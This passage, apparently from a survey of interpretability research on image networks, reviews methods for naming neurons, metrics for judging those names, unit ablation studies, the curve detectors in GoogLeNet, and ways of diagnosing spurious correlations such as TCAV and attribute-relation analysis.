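CLIP-Dissect (Oikarinen and Weng, 2023) needs neither labelled pixels nor descriptions of units. It uses CLIP to score how well each image in a pool matches each word on a list, then picks the word whose scores best match the unit's activations. The vocabulary is open because anyone can change the list. In *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025) ran it with Broden's concepts and with 20,000 English words, and found that it tends to choose more abstract names than Network Dissection, including "fostering"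 and "bibliographic". It is hard to say which images would show that such a name is wrong.

In 2024, Oikarinen and Weng replaced the single name with a weighted sum of concepts. The unit imagined earlier, with an activation of 4 for wheels and 2 for clock faces, would get roughly "4 × wheel + 2 × clock face", whereas a formula with OR would treat the two concepts as equal. The weighted sum predicts a number for every image, so researchers can compare its predictions with the unit's activations across their whole range.

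MAIA, also from 2024, is an AI agent that runs its own experiments. According to *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026), it combines software tools on its own and works in rounds, so one result can guide the next experiment. If a unit responds to photographs of lawn mowers on grass, an agent of this kind could test it on an image of a mower on concrete, even if the original collection has no such photograph.

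### A name that fits only the top images

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, illustrate the problem with six images: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A "pet" unit responds only to the dogs and the cat. They treat a name as a prediction that the unit will respond to every image the name fits. Recall is then the share of the activating images that the name fits, and precision is the share of the images it fits that activate the unit. (Yan and colleagues use the two terms the other way round, because they treat the unit as a detector of the concept.)

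| Name | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

"Animal" fits every image that activates the unit, so someone who sees only those images has no reason to reject it. The crowd workers who checked Network Dissection's names saw only such images, so their 71% approval in conv5 estimates recall and doesn't rule out names that are too general. Precision doesn't rule out names that are too narrow, since "dog" and "cat" each get a perfect score even though the unit responds to both.

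Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two tests of the metrics themselves. In the missing-labels test, they start with the correct name for a unit and randomly delete about half of its labels, which makes the name too specific. In the extra-labels test, they add labels to random images until there are about twice as many, which makes it too general. A good metric should give a lower score in both cases. They tried 18 metrics on units from vision and language models and on simulated units. The table shows how often the score fell for the real units:

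| Metric | Missing labels | Extra labels |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% |

Only five metrics passed, meaning that the score fell in more than 90% of cases in every version of the tests. They were correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, the F1-score (which combines precision and recall) and AUPRC (the area under the precision-recall curve).

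Most of the failures occur because units respond rarely. Suppose a unit responds to 5 images out of 10,000 and its name fits exactly those five. Adding five wrong labels lowers the accuracy from 1 to 0.9995, a drop of 0.0005, but the test requires a drop of 0.001. The same five labels lower the IoU from 1 to 0.5.

AUC is the chance that an activating image matches a unit's name better than a non-activating one does. Oikarinen and colleagues consider this metric close to the task that Zimmermann and colleagues used in 2023, in which people choose between two photographs. People can therefore do well in that experiment even if their idea of the unit is much too general.

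Oikarinen and colleagues also compared the metrics on units whose function was already known, such as class outputs. They measured how reliably each metric scored correct names above incorrect ones, where 1 is perfect. Correlation got 0.88, IoU 0.81 and recall 0.67. Correlation's result fell to 0.66 when half of the images came from the unit's strongest activations, a common way to save labelling effort. Class outputs are unusually easy to name, though, so the ranking may differ for units in the middle of a network. Oikarinen and colleagues describe passing their two tests as necessary but not sufficient.

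### Would other photographs give another name?

Even with a good metric, the highest-scoring name may owe its lead to the particular photographs in the pool. Yan and colleagues derived a limit on how much this can matter. If the list contains C names and the pool contains n independently drawn images, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the accuracy of the chosen name over all possible images is within 2r of the best on the list, where

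r = √(log(2C/δ) / (2n)).

With 1,197 names, 50,000 images and δ = 0.05, 2r is about 0.02. For IoU, n includes only the images that activate the unit or fit the name. If there are 500 of these for every name, 2r is about 0.21. Typical scores for units in the middle of a network are far lower (Mu and Andreas found an average of 0.059), so the guarantee is often of no use for them. The guarantee is also only relative to the other names on the list, all of which may be poor.

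Yan and colleagues also measured stability directly. They drew 100 new pools from the original one, allowing the same image to appear more than once, and named each unit again with each pool. The table shows how often the most common name appeared, averaged over units:

| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | 79.2% | 91.3% | 27.8% |
| CLIP-Dissect | 66.9% | 51.2% | 53.7% |

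On ResNet-50, covering 90% of the runs took an average of 2.08 names with Network Dissection and 3.11 with CLIP-Dissect. Yan and colleagues suggest that Network Dissection is more stable because it uses the location of the response, but this doesn't explain why it is so unstable on ConvNeXt.

They propose reporting a set of names instead of one, and prove a lower limit on the probability that the set contains the right name. The proof assumes that the right name is on the list and beats every other name by a fixed margin, which is not true of a unit that responds equally to wheels and clock faces. The proof also treats the 100 runs as independent, although they all draw on the same pool. If nearly every lawn mower in that pool stands on grass, the method may call a mower unit "grass" in all 100 runs.

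### Generating images from the name

Ji and colleagues test a name on new images. Their method, SIEVE, first drops units whose 99th-percentile activation isn't much higher than their median, because these units have no clear preference. For each remaining unit, it takes the 20 images that activate the unit most strongly, crops them to the active region, groups the crops and uses CLIP to find two names for each group. An image generator then draws pictures from each name, and SIEVE measures the activation rate, which is the share of these pictures that activate the unit more strongly than 99% of ordinary photographs do. For one unit of a ResNet-18, "curly dense coat" had a rate of 0.98 and "small round beards" had 0.26, although both names came from the unit's top images.

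This is an intervention on the input, so it can reveal when a name describes something that only occurs alongside what actually activates the unit. For the second-to-last layer of a ResNet-50, Ji and colleagues report an average activation rate of 86.29% for their method, compared with 57.91% for CLIP-Dissect and 45.01% for Network Dissection.

Much of that lead comes from discarding names. SIEVE calculates the average rate, removes every name below it, and reports the average of the rest. If four names have rates of 0.9, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.3, the average is 0.6, and removing the last two raises it to 0.85 without improving any name. Without this step, SIEVE's rate was 72.87%, still well above CLIP-Dissect's, but SIEVE had also dropped the units without a clear preference. The two methods were nearly tied on class outputs, where the right answer is known. With the same word list, the proposed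 name's similarity to the true label was 0.791 for SIEVE and 0.787 for CLIP-Dissect.

The generator must also be able to produce images like those the network was trained on. For a network trained on satellite images, SIEVE's activation rate fell to 75.45%, and Ji and colleagues show that the generated images looked quite different from the real ones.

The activation rate is what Oikarinen and colleagues call precision, so it can't detect a name that is too specific. For example, pictures of dogs would all activate the "pet" unit, so "dog" would get a perfect score. SIEVE's groups reduce this risk, because a separate group of cat images could add a second name. But SIEVE groups only the 20 images that activate a unit most strongly, so the unit for wheels and clock faces could still be named only "wheel".

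## Do units with clear meanings matter to the network's decisions?

Even if a unit's name is accurate, the network may not use the unit. To test whether it does, researchers ablate the unit (set its activation to zero) and measure how much worse the network performs. In 2018, two groups did this and drew nearly opposite conclusions from largely compatible results.

### Are selective units more important?

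Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, gave each unit a class selectivity score,

(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average over all the other classes. A unit that responds to only one class scores 1, and a unit that responds equally to all classes scores 0. They then ablated units one at a time and recorded how much the network's loss, a measure of its error over all classes, rose on test images.

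In a small non-convolutional network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage done by removing it was only 0.095. In an 11-layer CNN trained on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. Nearly all of that correlation came from the early layers, with no relationship in the later layers. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, removing selective units again did no more damage than removing others. Morcos and colleagues concluded that highly selective units might even harm a network, and that studying them through activation maximisation may be misleading.

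A unit can have a clear meaning without being highly class-selective, though. Suppose a network has ten classes, four of them vehicles, and a unit responds only to wheels, with an average activation of 2 for each vehicle class and 0 for the rest. Then μ_rest is 6/9 = 0.67, and the selectivity score is 1.33/2.67 = 0.5, although the unit is a perfect wheel detector. Morcos and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure selectivity for features such as wheels, and that their result may not extend to it.

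### Damage that an average hides

In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) repeated the experiment with AlexNet and ResNet-18 but recorded the accuracy for each class separately. One unit in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of scene responds to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. Removing a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy for the waterfall class by 50 points.

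Losses like these barely show in an average over many classes. If accuracy had changed only for youth hostels and bedrooms, the overall accuracy would have fallen by (23 + 15)/365 = 0.1 points. The average can also rank units misleadingly. Suppose that in a network with 100 classes, removing unit A lowers the accuracy for one class by 30 points, while removing unit B lowers it for every class by 1 point. The overall loss is 0.3 points for A and 1 point for B, so the unselective unit B appears more than three times as important.

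Zhou and colleagues found that the more selective a unit was, the less its removal reduced overall accuracy, as Morcos and colleagues had reported, but the more it reduced accuracy for the worst-hit class. For more than half of the units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy for at least one class by over 10 percentage points.

Picking the worst-hit of 365 classes exaggerates the damage, because some class will always do badly by chance. Zhou and colleagues therefore ablated random directions too, by rotating the layer's axes at random, setting one of the new coordinates to zero, and rotating back. This hurt the worst-hit class less than removing a real unit did. The result also supports the idea that single units are in some way special among all possible directions.

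Selectivity is still an unreliable guide to a particular unit's importance. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) reports a correlation with a magnitude of only about 0.22 between selectivity and the loss for the worst-hit class. Some highly selective units were critical for a class, but many were unimportant.

In a stricter test, Zhou and colleagues tried to predict which class would be most affected by removing a given unit. They trained a simple classifier on units from three copies of AlexNet, each trained from a different random start, using how well each unit matched each of about 1,200 concepts from Network Dissection. For units in two further copies, the classifier picked the right class out of 365 in 39% of cases. This links what a unit responds to with what the network uses it for, although it is not quite a prediction from the unit's name alone, because the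 classifier had to learn from earlier ablations which concepts go with which classes.

### The units behind one class

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, looked at how many units a class depends on. They used a VGG-16 trained on the same 365 scenes and removed each of the 512 units in its last convolutional layer in turn. For every class, they measured how well the network could still tell it from all the others, on a scale where guessing gives 50%. The four units that mattered most to "ski resort" responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. They then removed whole groups:

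| Units left in the layer | Ski resort against the rest (chance 50%) | All 365 classes (chance 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| All but the 4 most important | 64.0% | not given |
| All but the 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the 20 most important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The middle column understates the damage. It presumably averages the share of ski resorts that the network recognises and the share of other scenes that it rejects. If the network rejects nearly all other scenes, 81.4% means it recognises about 63% of ski resorts. That share falls to about 28% without the 4 units and about 7% without the 20.

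The pattern for ski resorts held for other classes too. When Bau and colleagues removed the 20 most important units for each class, accuracy for that class fell to 53.0% on average. Keeping only those 20 units and removing the rest lowered accuracy by an average of 3.6 points. They ranked the units on training images and measured the drop in accuracy on separate images, so units that had seemed important by chance could not inflate the result.

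This experiment is good evidence that units with clear meanings matter to the network's decisions, because Bau and colleagues selected the ski resort units for the damage their removal caused, not for their names. However, whether the names suit a ski resort is a matter of judgement, and "sky" or "person" would have seemed just as sensible. Units that mattered to many classes also matched their concepts more closely, which is more systematic evidence. But ablation doesn't test whether a unit's name is right, since removing the "snow" unit would do the same damage if it actually responded to any large white area.

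### Training networks without selective units

Ablation shows what happens when a network loses a unit that it was trained to rely on. It can't show whether the network needed selective units in the first place. To test this, Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, changed the training itself. They trained networks to minimise

classification loss − α × average class selectivity.

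A negative α penalises selective units and a positive α rewards them.

In a ResNet-18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, the penalty at α = −1 lowered average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. Accuracy was back to about its original level at a selectivity of 0.12, and it dropped once selectivity was below 0.10. A ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10 lost only about 2 percentage points of accuracy when its selectivity fell to a twentieth of the normal level. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy even at the smallest value of α tested, and at α = 5 the ResNet-18's accuracy was down to about 25%.

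The penalty might only move selectivity from single units to combinations of units. Leavitt and Morcos checked for this by searching each layer for the most selective directions. These also became less selective as the penalty grew, except in the last two convolutional layers, where they stayed about as selective as in ordinary networks. The bed unit and the ski resort units come from the last convolutional layer, where the penalised networks may well have kept the same kind of information in a different form.

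A network can classify images well with much less selective units, but an ordinary network may still depend on the selective units it has. Zhou and colleagues' AlexNet, for example, depended on its bed unit to recognise bedrooms. It is also unclear how far the benefit of low selectivity extends. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) points out that Leavitt and Morcos tested nothing larger than ResNet-18 and Tiny ImageNet. It also describes their follow-up, in which lower selectivity made networks more robust to natural disturbances of the image but less robust to adversarial attacks.

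### What ablation can miss

If two units carry the same information, removing either one may not change the network's answer. Suppose two bed units each have an activation of 3, the score for "bedroom" is twice their sum, and the highest score for any other class is 5. The bedroom score is 12 with both units, 6 with one, and 0 with neither. The network gives the right answer until both units are removed, so testing them separately would suggest that neither matters.

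There is evidence of redundancy among units in real networks. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found that several units represented some features redundantly. According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), Amjad and colleagues confirmed the result of Morcos and colleagues for single units, but when they removed several units together, selectivity appeared to be mildly beneficial. Zhou and colleagues removed units one at a time, each time choosing the unit whose removal most damaged a given class. The class lost about 28 points after five units and more than 40 after ten, while removing random units had almost no effect. Testing every combination is impractical, since a layer of 512 units already has 130,816 pairs.

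Ablation can also exaggerate a unit's importance. If a unit's activation is nearly always between 4 and 6, setting it to zero gives the next layer an input it never received in training, and the damage may come from that and not from the missing information. Setting the activation to its average keeps this unit within its usual range, but in the CIFAR-10 networks of Morcos and colleagues, using averages did more damage than using zeros, probably because many units are inactive for most images. A unit that is at 0 for 90% of images and at 10 for the rest has an average of 1, a value it never takes. The better constant therefore depends on the unit, and a large effect is more convincing if it appears with both constants.

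### Ten curve detectors

In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) studied ten units in far greater depth. These units, in layer mixed3b of GoogLeNet, seem to detect curves, each in a different orientation. Curves are easy to draw, and the layer is close enough to the input for researchers to trace the computation back to the pixels.

One of the researchers labelled over 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly they activated unit 379. He sorted them into curves in the unit's orientation, imperfect curves, curves in other orientations, and images without a curve. The images that activated the unit strongly were nearly all curves. But strong activations are rare, and many images that activated it weakly had no curve visible to him. Cammarata and colleagues estimate that curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the unit's total activation when each activation is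 weighted by its size and frequency.

They attribute the remainder to labelling errors and noise, because heat-map-like pictures of what had activated the unit often showed faint curves that the labeller had missed. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the pictures combine units from the previous layer according to their weights in the curve detector. Many of those units detect curves themselves, so the pictures would tend to look curved even if the image contained no curve.

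Cammarata and colleagues got clearer results with drawn curves, whose orientation and radius they varied. Some curves activated units by up to 24 standard deviations more than the average image did. The units responded to a wide range of radii, and changes in colour or brightness hardly affected them. Sharp angles activated the units less, but the activation rose as the corner was rounded into an arc. However, barely visible changes to a curve could shift the activation by several standard deviations.

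When photographs that activated one unit were rotated, that unit's activation faded and the unit for the next orientation became active. Together, the ten units cover most orientations, leaving two large gaps and some smaller ones. Units that respond to curves in two orientations partly fill these gaps. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, later used sparse autoencoders to find more curve detectors in the gaps that are spread over several units.

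### Reading the weights and writing them by hand

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues explain in *Zoom In* (2020) how the network builds a curve detector. The previous layer contains simpler detectors for short pieces of curve, and a 5×5 grid of weights connects each of these to each of the ten curve detectors. The positive weights in a grid lie along an arc if the two detectors it connects have similar orientations, and the weights along the arc are negative if the orientations are opposite.

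Suppose the arc runs through five cells, with weights of +1 for pieces that follow it and −1 for pieces that bend the opposite way. A matching curve follows the arc in all five cells and scores 5. A flatter line that follows it in only two cells scores 2, and a curve that bends the opposite way scores −5, which the rectifier turns into 0. The grids for the other curve detectors show the same pattern, rotated.

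The real weights are less tidy. Each grid combines two successive sets of weights and leaves out the rectifier between them. Olah and colleagues also don't understand the role of many smaller weights.

To check their reading of the curve detectors, the researchers tried to rebuild them without copying any weights. In the slides for his 2020 talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah describes a small Python program that filled in the weights for hundreds of neurons over five layers. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, compared the result with GoogLeNet on drawn curves and found that the hand-written units approximated the originals across a range of radii and orientations. The test is demanding because a wrong account of the algorithm would probably have produced units that behave differently. But it doesn't show whether GoogLeNet would classify photographs as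 well with the hand-written units in place of its own, and the small weights that nobody understands might matter more for that task.

This evidence is also mostly about what activates the curve detectors, and little of it concerns their effect on the final label. Olah and colleagues give seven arguments that the units detect curves. The one closest to the output is that units for circles and spirals in later layers take input from the curve detectors. The slides do mention that removing another unit, which responds to heads and necks facing right, caused the network to misclassify animals facing right, as the unit's name would suggest.

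Cammarata and colleagues expected to spend a week studying the curve detectors but spent months. They say they understood the basics at first glance, and that this is usually possible for other groups of units too. The first five layers alone contain 1,056 neurons, according to *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1*. In his talk, Olah estimated that his team understood about 3,000 of the network's roughly 10,000 neurons "quite well". Very few of those can have been studied for months, as the ten curve detectors were.

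## Can diagnosis find faults in what a network has learned?

A network can depend on units with clear meanings and still have learned the wrong thing. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, cite a network trained to detect hip fractures in X-rays that relied partly on the type of scanner. Scanner type is a spurious cue, meaning that it correlates with the label in the training data but isn't what the label means. As with the lipstick network, testing on data that contains the same cue doesn't reveal the fault.

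Diagnostic methods can help a doctor who already suspects that a network's predictions depend on which scanner was used. Finding such a fault when nobody suspects it is much harder, and most successes so far have confirmed existing suspicions.

### Comparing attributes with common sense

Zhang, Wang and Zhu (2017), in *Examining CNN Representations With Respect To Dataset Bias*, looked for faults without using any test images. They trained an AlexNet on CelebA, a collection of more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities, to predict 40 attributes such as "smiling" and "black hair". They then checked whether attributes that should have nothing to do with each other relied on the same features:

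1. For each training image, use the gradient to write the attribute's score as a weighted sum of the activations in the first convolutional layer, plus a constant.
2. Keep a small set of activations that reproduces the score well across the training images, and set the other weights to zero.
3. Compute the cosine similarity between the weights for two attributes. It is near 1 if they rely on the same evidence, near 0 if they rely on unrelated evidence, and near −1 if evidence for one counts against the other.

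Suppose there are only three activations, one each for the mouth, the eyes and the hair. If "smiling" has the weights (1, 0, 0) and "black hair" has (0, 0, 1), the similarity is 0, as it should be. But if both attributes also rely on the eyes, the weights are (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1), and the similarity is 0.5. The first layer suits this comparison because its fine grid separates edges on the mouth from edges in the hair.

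Zhang and colleagues also labelled pairs of attributes by how they ought to be related, with 549 pairs unrelated, 18 probably positive, 21 probably negative and 9 definitely negative, such as black hair and blond hair. For each label, they used the mean and spread of the similarities over all its pairs as the expectation, assuming that the network had learned most of those pairs well. They then used the KL divergence to measure how far each pair departed from this expectation.

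For example, we might expect an unrelated pair to have a similarity below −0.2 in 10% of images, between −0.2 and 0.2 in 80%, and above 0.2 in 10%. If the network's actual shares are 10%, 40% and 50%, the divergence is 0.1 × log(0.1/0.1) + 0.8 × log(0.8/0.4) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5) = 0.39. The divergence is 0 if the actual shares match the expected ones.

"Wearing lipstick" had one of the four highest divergences of any attribute, although the network got it wrong in only 8.1% of images, compared with an average of 11.1%. Both can be true. Suppose half of the faces wear lipstick, and 92% of those also wear eye make-up, but only 8% of the rest do. A network that judges lipstick only by eye make-up would then be wrong 8% of the time, both on the training images and on any test set drawn from the same collection.

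The edited faces mentioned at the start support this diagnosis, because altering the mouth, which should matter most, hardly changed the score. But the published illustration shows only two faces, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens.

### Do the diagnosed faults cause errors?

Zhang and colleagues distinguish blind spots, where the network has missed a relation that people expect, from failure modes, where it has learned a strong relation that people reject. A network with a failure mode should do badly on images that break the learned relation. For example, if it associates smiling with black hair, it should do badly on smiling people with fair hair or unsmiling people with black hair. The method picks whichever combination is rarer in the training set.

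To test the failure modes, they compared the network's accuracy on these combinations with its accuracy on ordinary images. They also tried a baseline that picks rare combinations of labels without looking inside the network. They did the same for a second AlexNet, trained on photographs from the SUN Attribute database of scenes. The table gives the average fall in accuracy, in percentage points:

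| Failure modes tested | Relations inside the network | Label counts only |
|---|---|---|
| Faces, top 5 | 33.6 | 13.7 |
| Faces, top 25 | 17.8 | 8.5 |
| Scenes, top 40 | 29.7 | 27.5 |
| Scenes, top 50 | 26.9 | 23.7 |

For the top five combinations of face attributes, accuracy fell from 74% to 40%, below the 50% expected from random guessing. Looking inside the network clearly helped with faces, but for scenes it improved on label counts alone by only two or three points.

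In another experiment, the researchers trained 70 networks after introducing bias by removing some or all of the training images in which only one of two chosen attributes was present. The divergence usually fell as they put images back. But the same amount of bias affected some pairs much more than others, so counting labels can't replace examining the network. A small bias between "heavy make-up" and "pointy nose" distorted the network a lot, while "male" and "oval face" were hardly affected.

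The method's findings are only as reliable as the relations people state. One supposed blind spot was that the network hadn't learned a positive relation between "attractive" and "wearing a necktie", which may not be a fault. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that indirect relations are hard to label, such as rosy cheeks being some evidence of lipstick. They suggest leaving out pairs for which no label seems trustworthy.

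This method can flag "lipstick" without anyone having suspected it, so it comes closer to discovering faults than a test of a single suspicion does. But it can only find faults that are relations between two labelled attributes. If all the faces with lipstick came from one photographer whose logo was in the corner, the network could rely on the logo, and the method would miss this because the logo isn't a labelled attribute.

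### Looking for confident mistakes

In *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016) searched for errors that a classifier makes with high confidence. In their main example, the training set contains black dogs and cats of other colours. A classifier can separate the two by colour alone, and will then confidently label a white dog as a cat. The researchers assume that such errors cluster together, so finding one mislabelled white dog makes it worth checking similar images.

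One diagnostic method needs only the classifier's labels and confidence scores for a pool of images, a list of features for each image, and a person who can supply a limited number of true labels. It first takes the images that the classifier labelled as cats with high confidence and divides them into groups. Images in a group should have similar features and confidence scores, and a short description should cover them all.

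The method then has to decide which group to label from next. It treats this as a bandit problem, named after a gambler choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts. It takes one image from every group, and after that always picks the group with the highest value of

average payoff + √(2 log N / n),

where n is the number of images checked in that group and N is the total for all groups. With the settings for the image experiment, finding an error pays 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, and checking a correctly labelled image costs 0.2. The second term favours groups that the person has hardly checked.

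Suppose a person has found 6 errors among 10 images from group A and none among 2 images from group B. The average payoffs are 0.4 and −0.2, and the second terms are 0.70 and 1.58. Group B has the higher total, 1.38 to 1.10, so the next image comes from B. If it is correctly labelled too, B drops to 1.11 and A rises to 1.12, and the search returns to A. (The full method also corrects for the images that it has already used up.)

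Lakkaraju and colleagues tested this on 25,000 photographs of cats and dogs, using half for training and half for the search. In the training half, they kept only black dogs and cats of other colours. They then let the search check 20% of the images that the classifier had confidently called cats. It did better than checking images at random, checking the least confident ones, or checking those least like the training set. Three of its groups were white chihuahuas, white cats and brown dogs, and the search focused less on the white cats, where there were few errors.

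Zhang and Zhu present this as a way to find blind spots in a CNN's feature space, but the image experiments used decision trees and logistic regression as classifiers. These took as input a list of the superpixels (small image regions) present in each image. The only neural network in the experiments classified product reviews.

The method could in principle use a CNN's activations as its features, but these might not distinguish the errors from the correct cases, as Lakkaraju and colleagues require. A CNN that has learned to rely on colour might give a white dog and a white cat nearly the same activations in its last layers, so the method would put both in the same group. Features from an earlier layer or another network might work better.

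Unlike the comparison of attributes, this search can find a fault that nobody has described beforehand. But it can only find a fault if the pool contains examples of it, in this case white dogs, and if someone can recognise them as dogs.

### Testing a concept of one's own choice

With concept activation vectors, a researcher can ask whether a class depends on almost any visual concept, even one that has no label in the training set. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, call the procedure TCAV, short for "testing with concept activation vectors". To test whether stripes matter to the class "zebra", they:

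1. collect photographs of striped things, and random photographs for comparison;
2. run both sets through the frozen network and record the activations in one layer;
3. train a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart, and take the direction v at right angles to its boundary, pointing towards the striped side;
4. calculate, for every zebra photograph, whether a small step along v would raise the score for "zebra".

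If f(x) is the list of the layer's activations for image x, and h is the class score as a function of these activations, the sensitivity of the score to the concept is

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v,

where ∇h is the gradient of the score with respect to the activations. In a layer with two units, suppose v has the weights 0.6 and 0.8. A zebra photograph with the gradient (3, 1) has a sensitivity of 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6, and one with the gradient (−2, 1) has a sensitivity of −0.4. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images with a positive sensitivity:

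TCAV score = (number of class images with S(x) > 0) / (number of class images).

If S is positive for 800 of 1,000 zebra photographs, the score is 0.8, even if all 800 sensitivities are tiny. The score depends only on the sign of S, not its size.

A classifier trained on two random sets of photographs also produces a direction, which can score highly for some class. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random photographs for comparison. They keep the concept only if a t-test shows that its average score differs from 0.5. In one layer of GoogLeNet, the test rejected "dotted" for zebras despite its high score.

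A concept can pass this test without being important. If the scores from 500 runs have a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard error of their average is 0.1/√500 ≈ 0.0045, so an average of 0.52 passes easily. The runs also vary only the random photographs, so they don't test whether a different set of striped photographs would have given a different result.

Some results for GoogLeNet and Inception v3 were reassuring, such as the importance of red for fire engines. Others suggested that the networks had learned spurious cues. The concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", and "arms" mattered for "dumbbell". The result for arms confirmed a suspicion raised earlier by a synthesised picture of a dumbbell, which showed an arm holding it. Kim and colleagues needed only 30 photographs per concept from an image search for this test.

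TCAV was also tried on a network that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. The network often rated mild cases (level 1) as moderate (level 2). A type of aneurysm typical of the higher level had a relatively high TCAV score for level 1, which may explain the mistake. A doctor who saw the results said she would like to tell the network to give this sign less weight for level 1.

### A check with a known answer

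Kim and colleagues tested TCAV in a case where they knew roughly what the answer should be. They trained four networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written in the image. In one training set every caption was right, and in the others a growing share was wrong. They then measured each network's accuracy on images without captions. If it stayed high, the network must have relied on the photograph.

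All four networks recognised cabs without captions, and each had a high TCAV score for the photograph. For cucumbers, both accuracy without captions and the TCAV score for the photograph rose as the training captions became less reliable.

In a separate experiment, fifty crowd workers looked at gradient-based attribution maps for two of the networks and judged how much the photograph and the caption mattered to each network. They identified the more important one in 52% of cases, where guessing would give 50%, and they were about as confident when wrong as when right. The maps therefore gave little help even when people knew which two cues to consider. The experiment didn't test whether people would judge better with TCAV scores, so it doesn't directly compare the two methods.

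### Concepts that come bundled together

The direction for a concept can include other things that its example photographs have in common. Kim and colleagues defined the concept "CEO" with photographs of chief executives, then sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to it. The top three were pinstripes, evidently because the concept also included suits or ties. Kim and colleagues also note that related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, often have overlapping directions.

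This can produce a high score for a concept the network doesn't use. Suppose one unit detects lawn mowers and another detects grass, and the score for the class "lawn mower" depends only on the first, so its gradient is always (1, 0). Suppose also that many of the photographs collected to represent grass show mowers too, and the classifier learns the direction (0.6, 0.8) for "grass". Then S(x) = 0.6 for every image, and the TCAV score for grass is 1, the maximum. The significance test wouldn't detect this error, because every repetition uses the same photographs of grass.

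Kim and colleagues suggest comparing related concepts directly. The classifier for brown hair would learn to separate it from black hair instead of from random photographs, which should remove much of what the two have in common. In the example, comparing grass with photographs of mowers on concrete would help, but the researcher would have to think of the mowers first.

An attacker can also mislead the method deliberately. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021) describes attacks meant to make concept-based tools produce absurd results like the one in its title.

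### Influential training images and adversarial images

Influence functions trace a network's error on one image back to the training images. They estimate how the loss on a test image would change if one training image counted for more in training:

influence = −(gradient of the test image's loss) · H⁻¹ · (gradient of the training image's loss),

where both gradients are with respect to the weights, and H describes how the total training loss curves as the weights change. For a network with a single weight, gradients of 3 and 4 and a curvature of 2 give −3 × 4/2 = −6, so giving this training image more weight would lower the test loss. If the most influential images for a hip fracture all came from one scanner, that would be a useful hint. But computing H is impractical for a large network, and Adebayo and colleagues cite evidence that the estimates can be inaccurate for deep networks. They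 calculated them on a simpler, linear imitation of the network instead.

Adversarial images can also be used for diagnosis, and Zhang and Zhu describe them as a way to locate weak points in the feature space. A change too faint to see shows only that the network is fragile, not which concept it has learned wrongly. Larger changes that people can recognise are more informative, and searching for them produced some of the best results in the planted-fault tests below.

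### When nobody mentions the cue

Adebayo and colleagues trained networks with known faults and tested whether explanations would reveal them. They used X-rays of hands (to estimate bone age), X-rays of knees, and photographs of dogs. In each faulty network's training set, one class came with a spurious cue (a hospital tag, vertical stripes, or a blurred background). To confirm that a network had learned the cue, they added it to images from other classes. They counted the network as faulty if it then assigned more than 85% of these images to the cue's class, and as normal if it did so for fewer than 10% for every cue and class.

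They then compared attribution maps using a measure of structural similarity, where 1 means identical. Values between 0.2 and 0.4 indicate weak similarity, and values above 0.75 indicate high similarity. These are the results for the hospital tag on hand X-rays:

| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty network's map of a tagged image, and the tag's true location | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
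| Normal network's map of a tagged image, and the tag's true location | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Both networks' maps of an image without a tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

A bright patch over a tag is weak evidence that the network uses the tag. The maps highlight the tag when the network relies on it (first row), but they also highlight it to a considerable extent when the network does not use it (second row). For the dog photographs, the plain gradient map matched the tag slightly better in the normal network (0.76) than in the faulty one (0.71).

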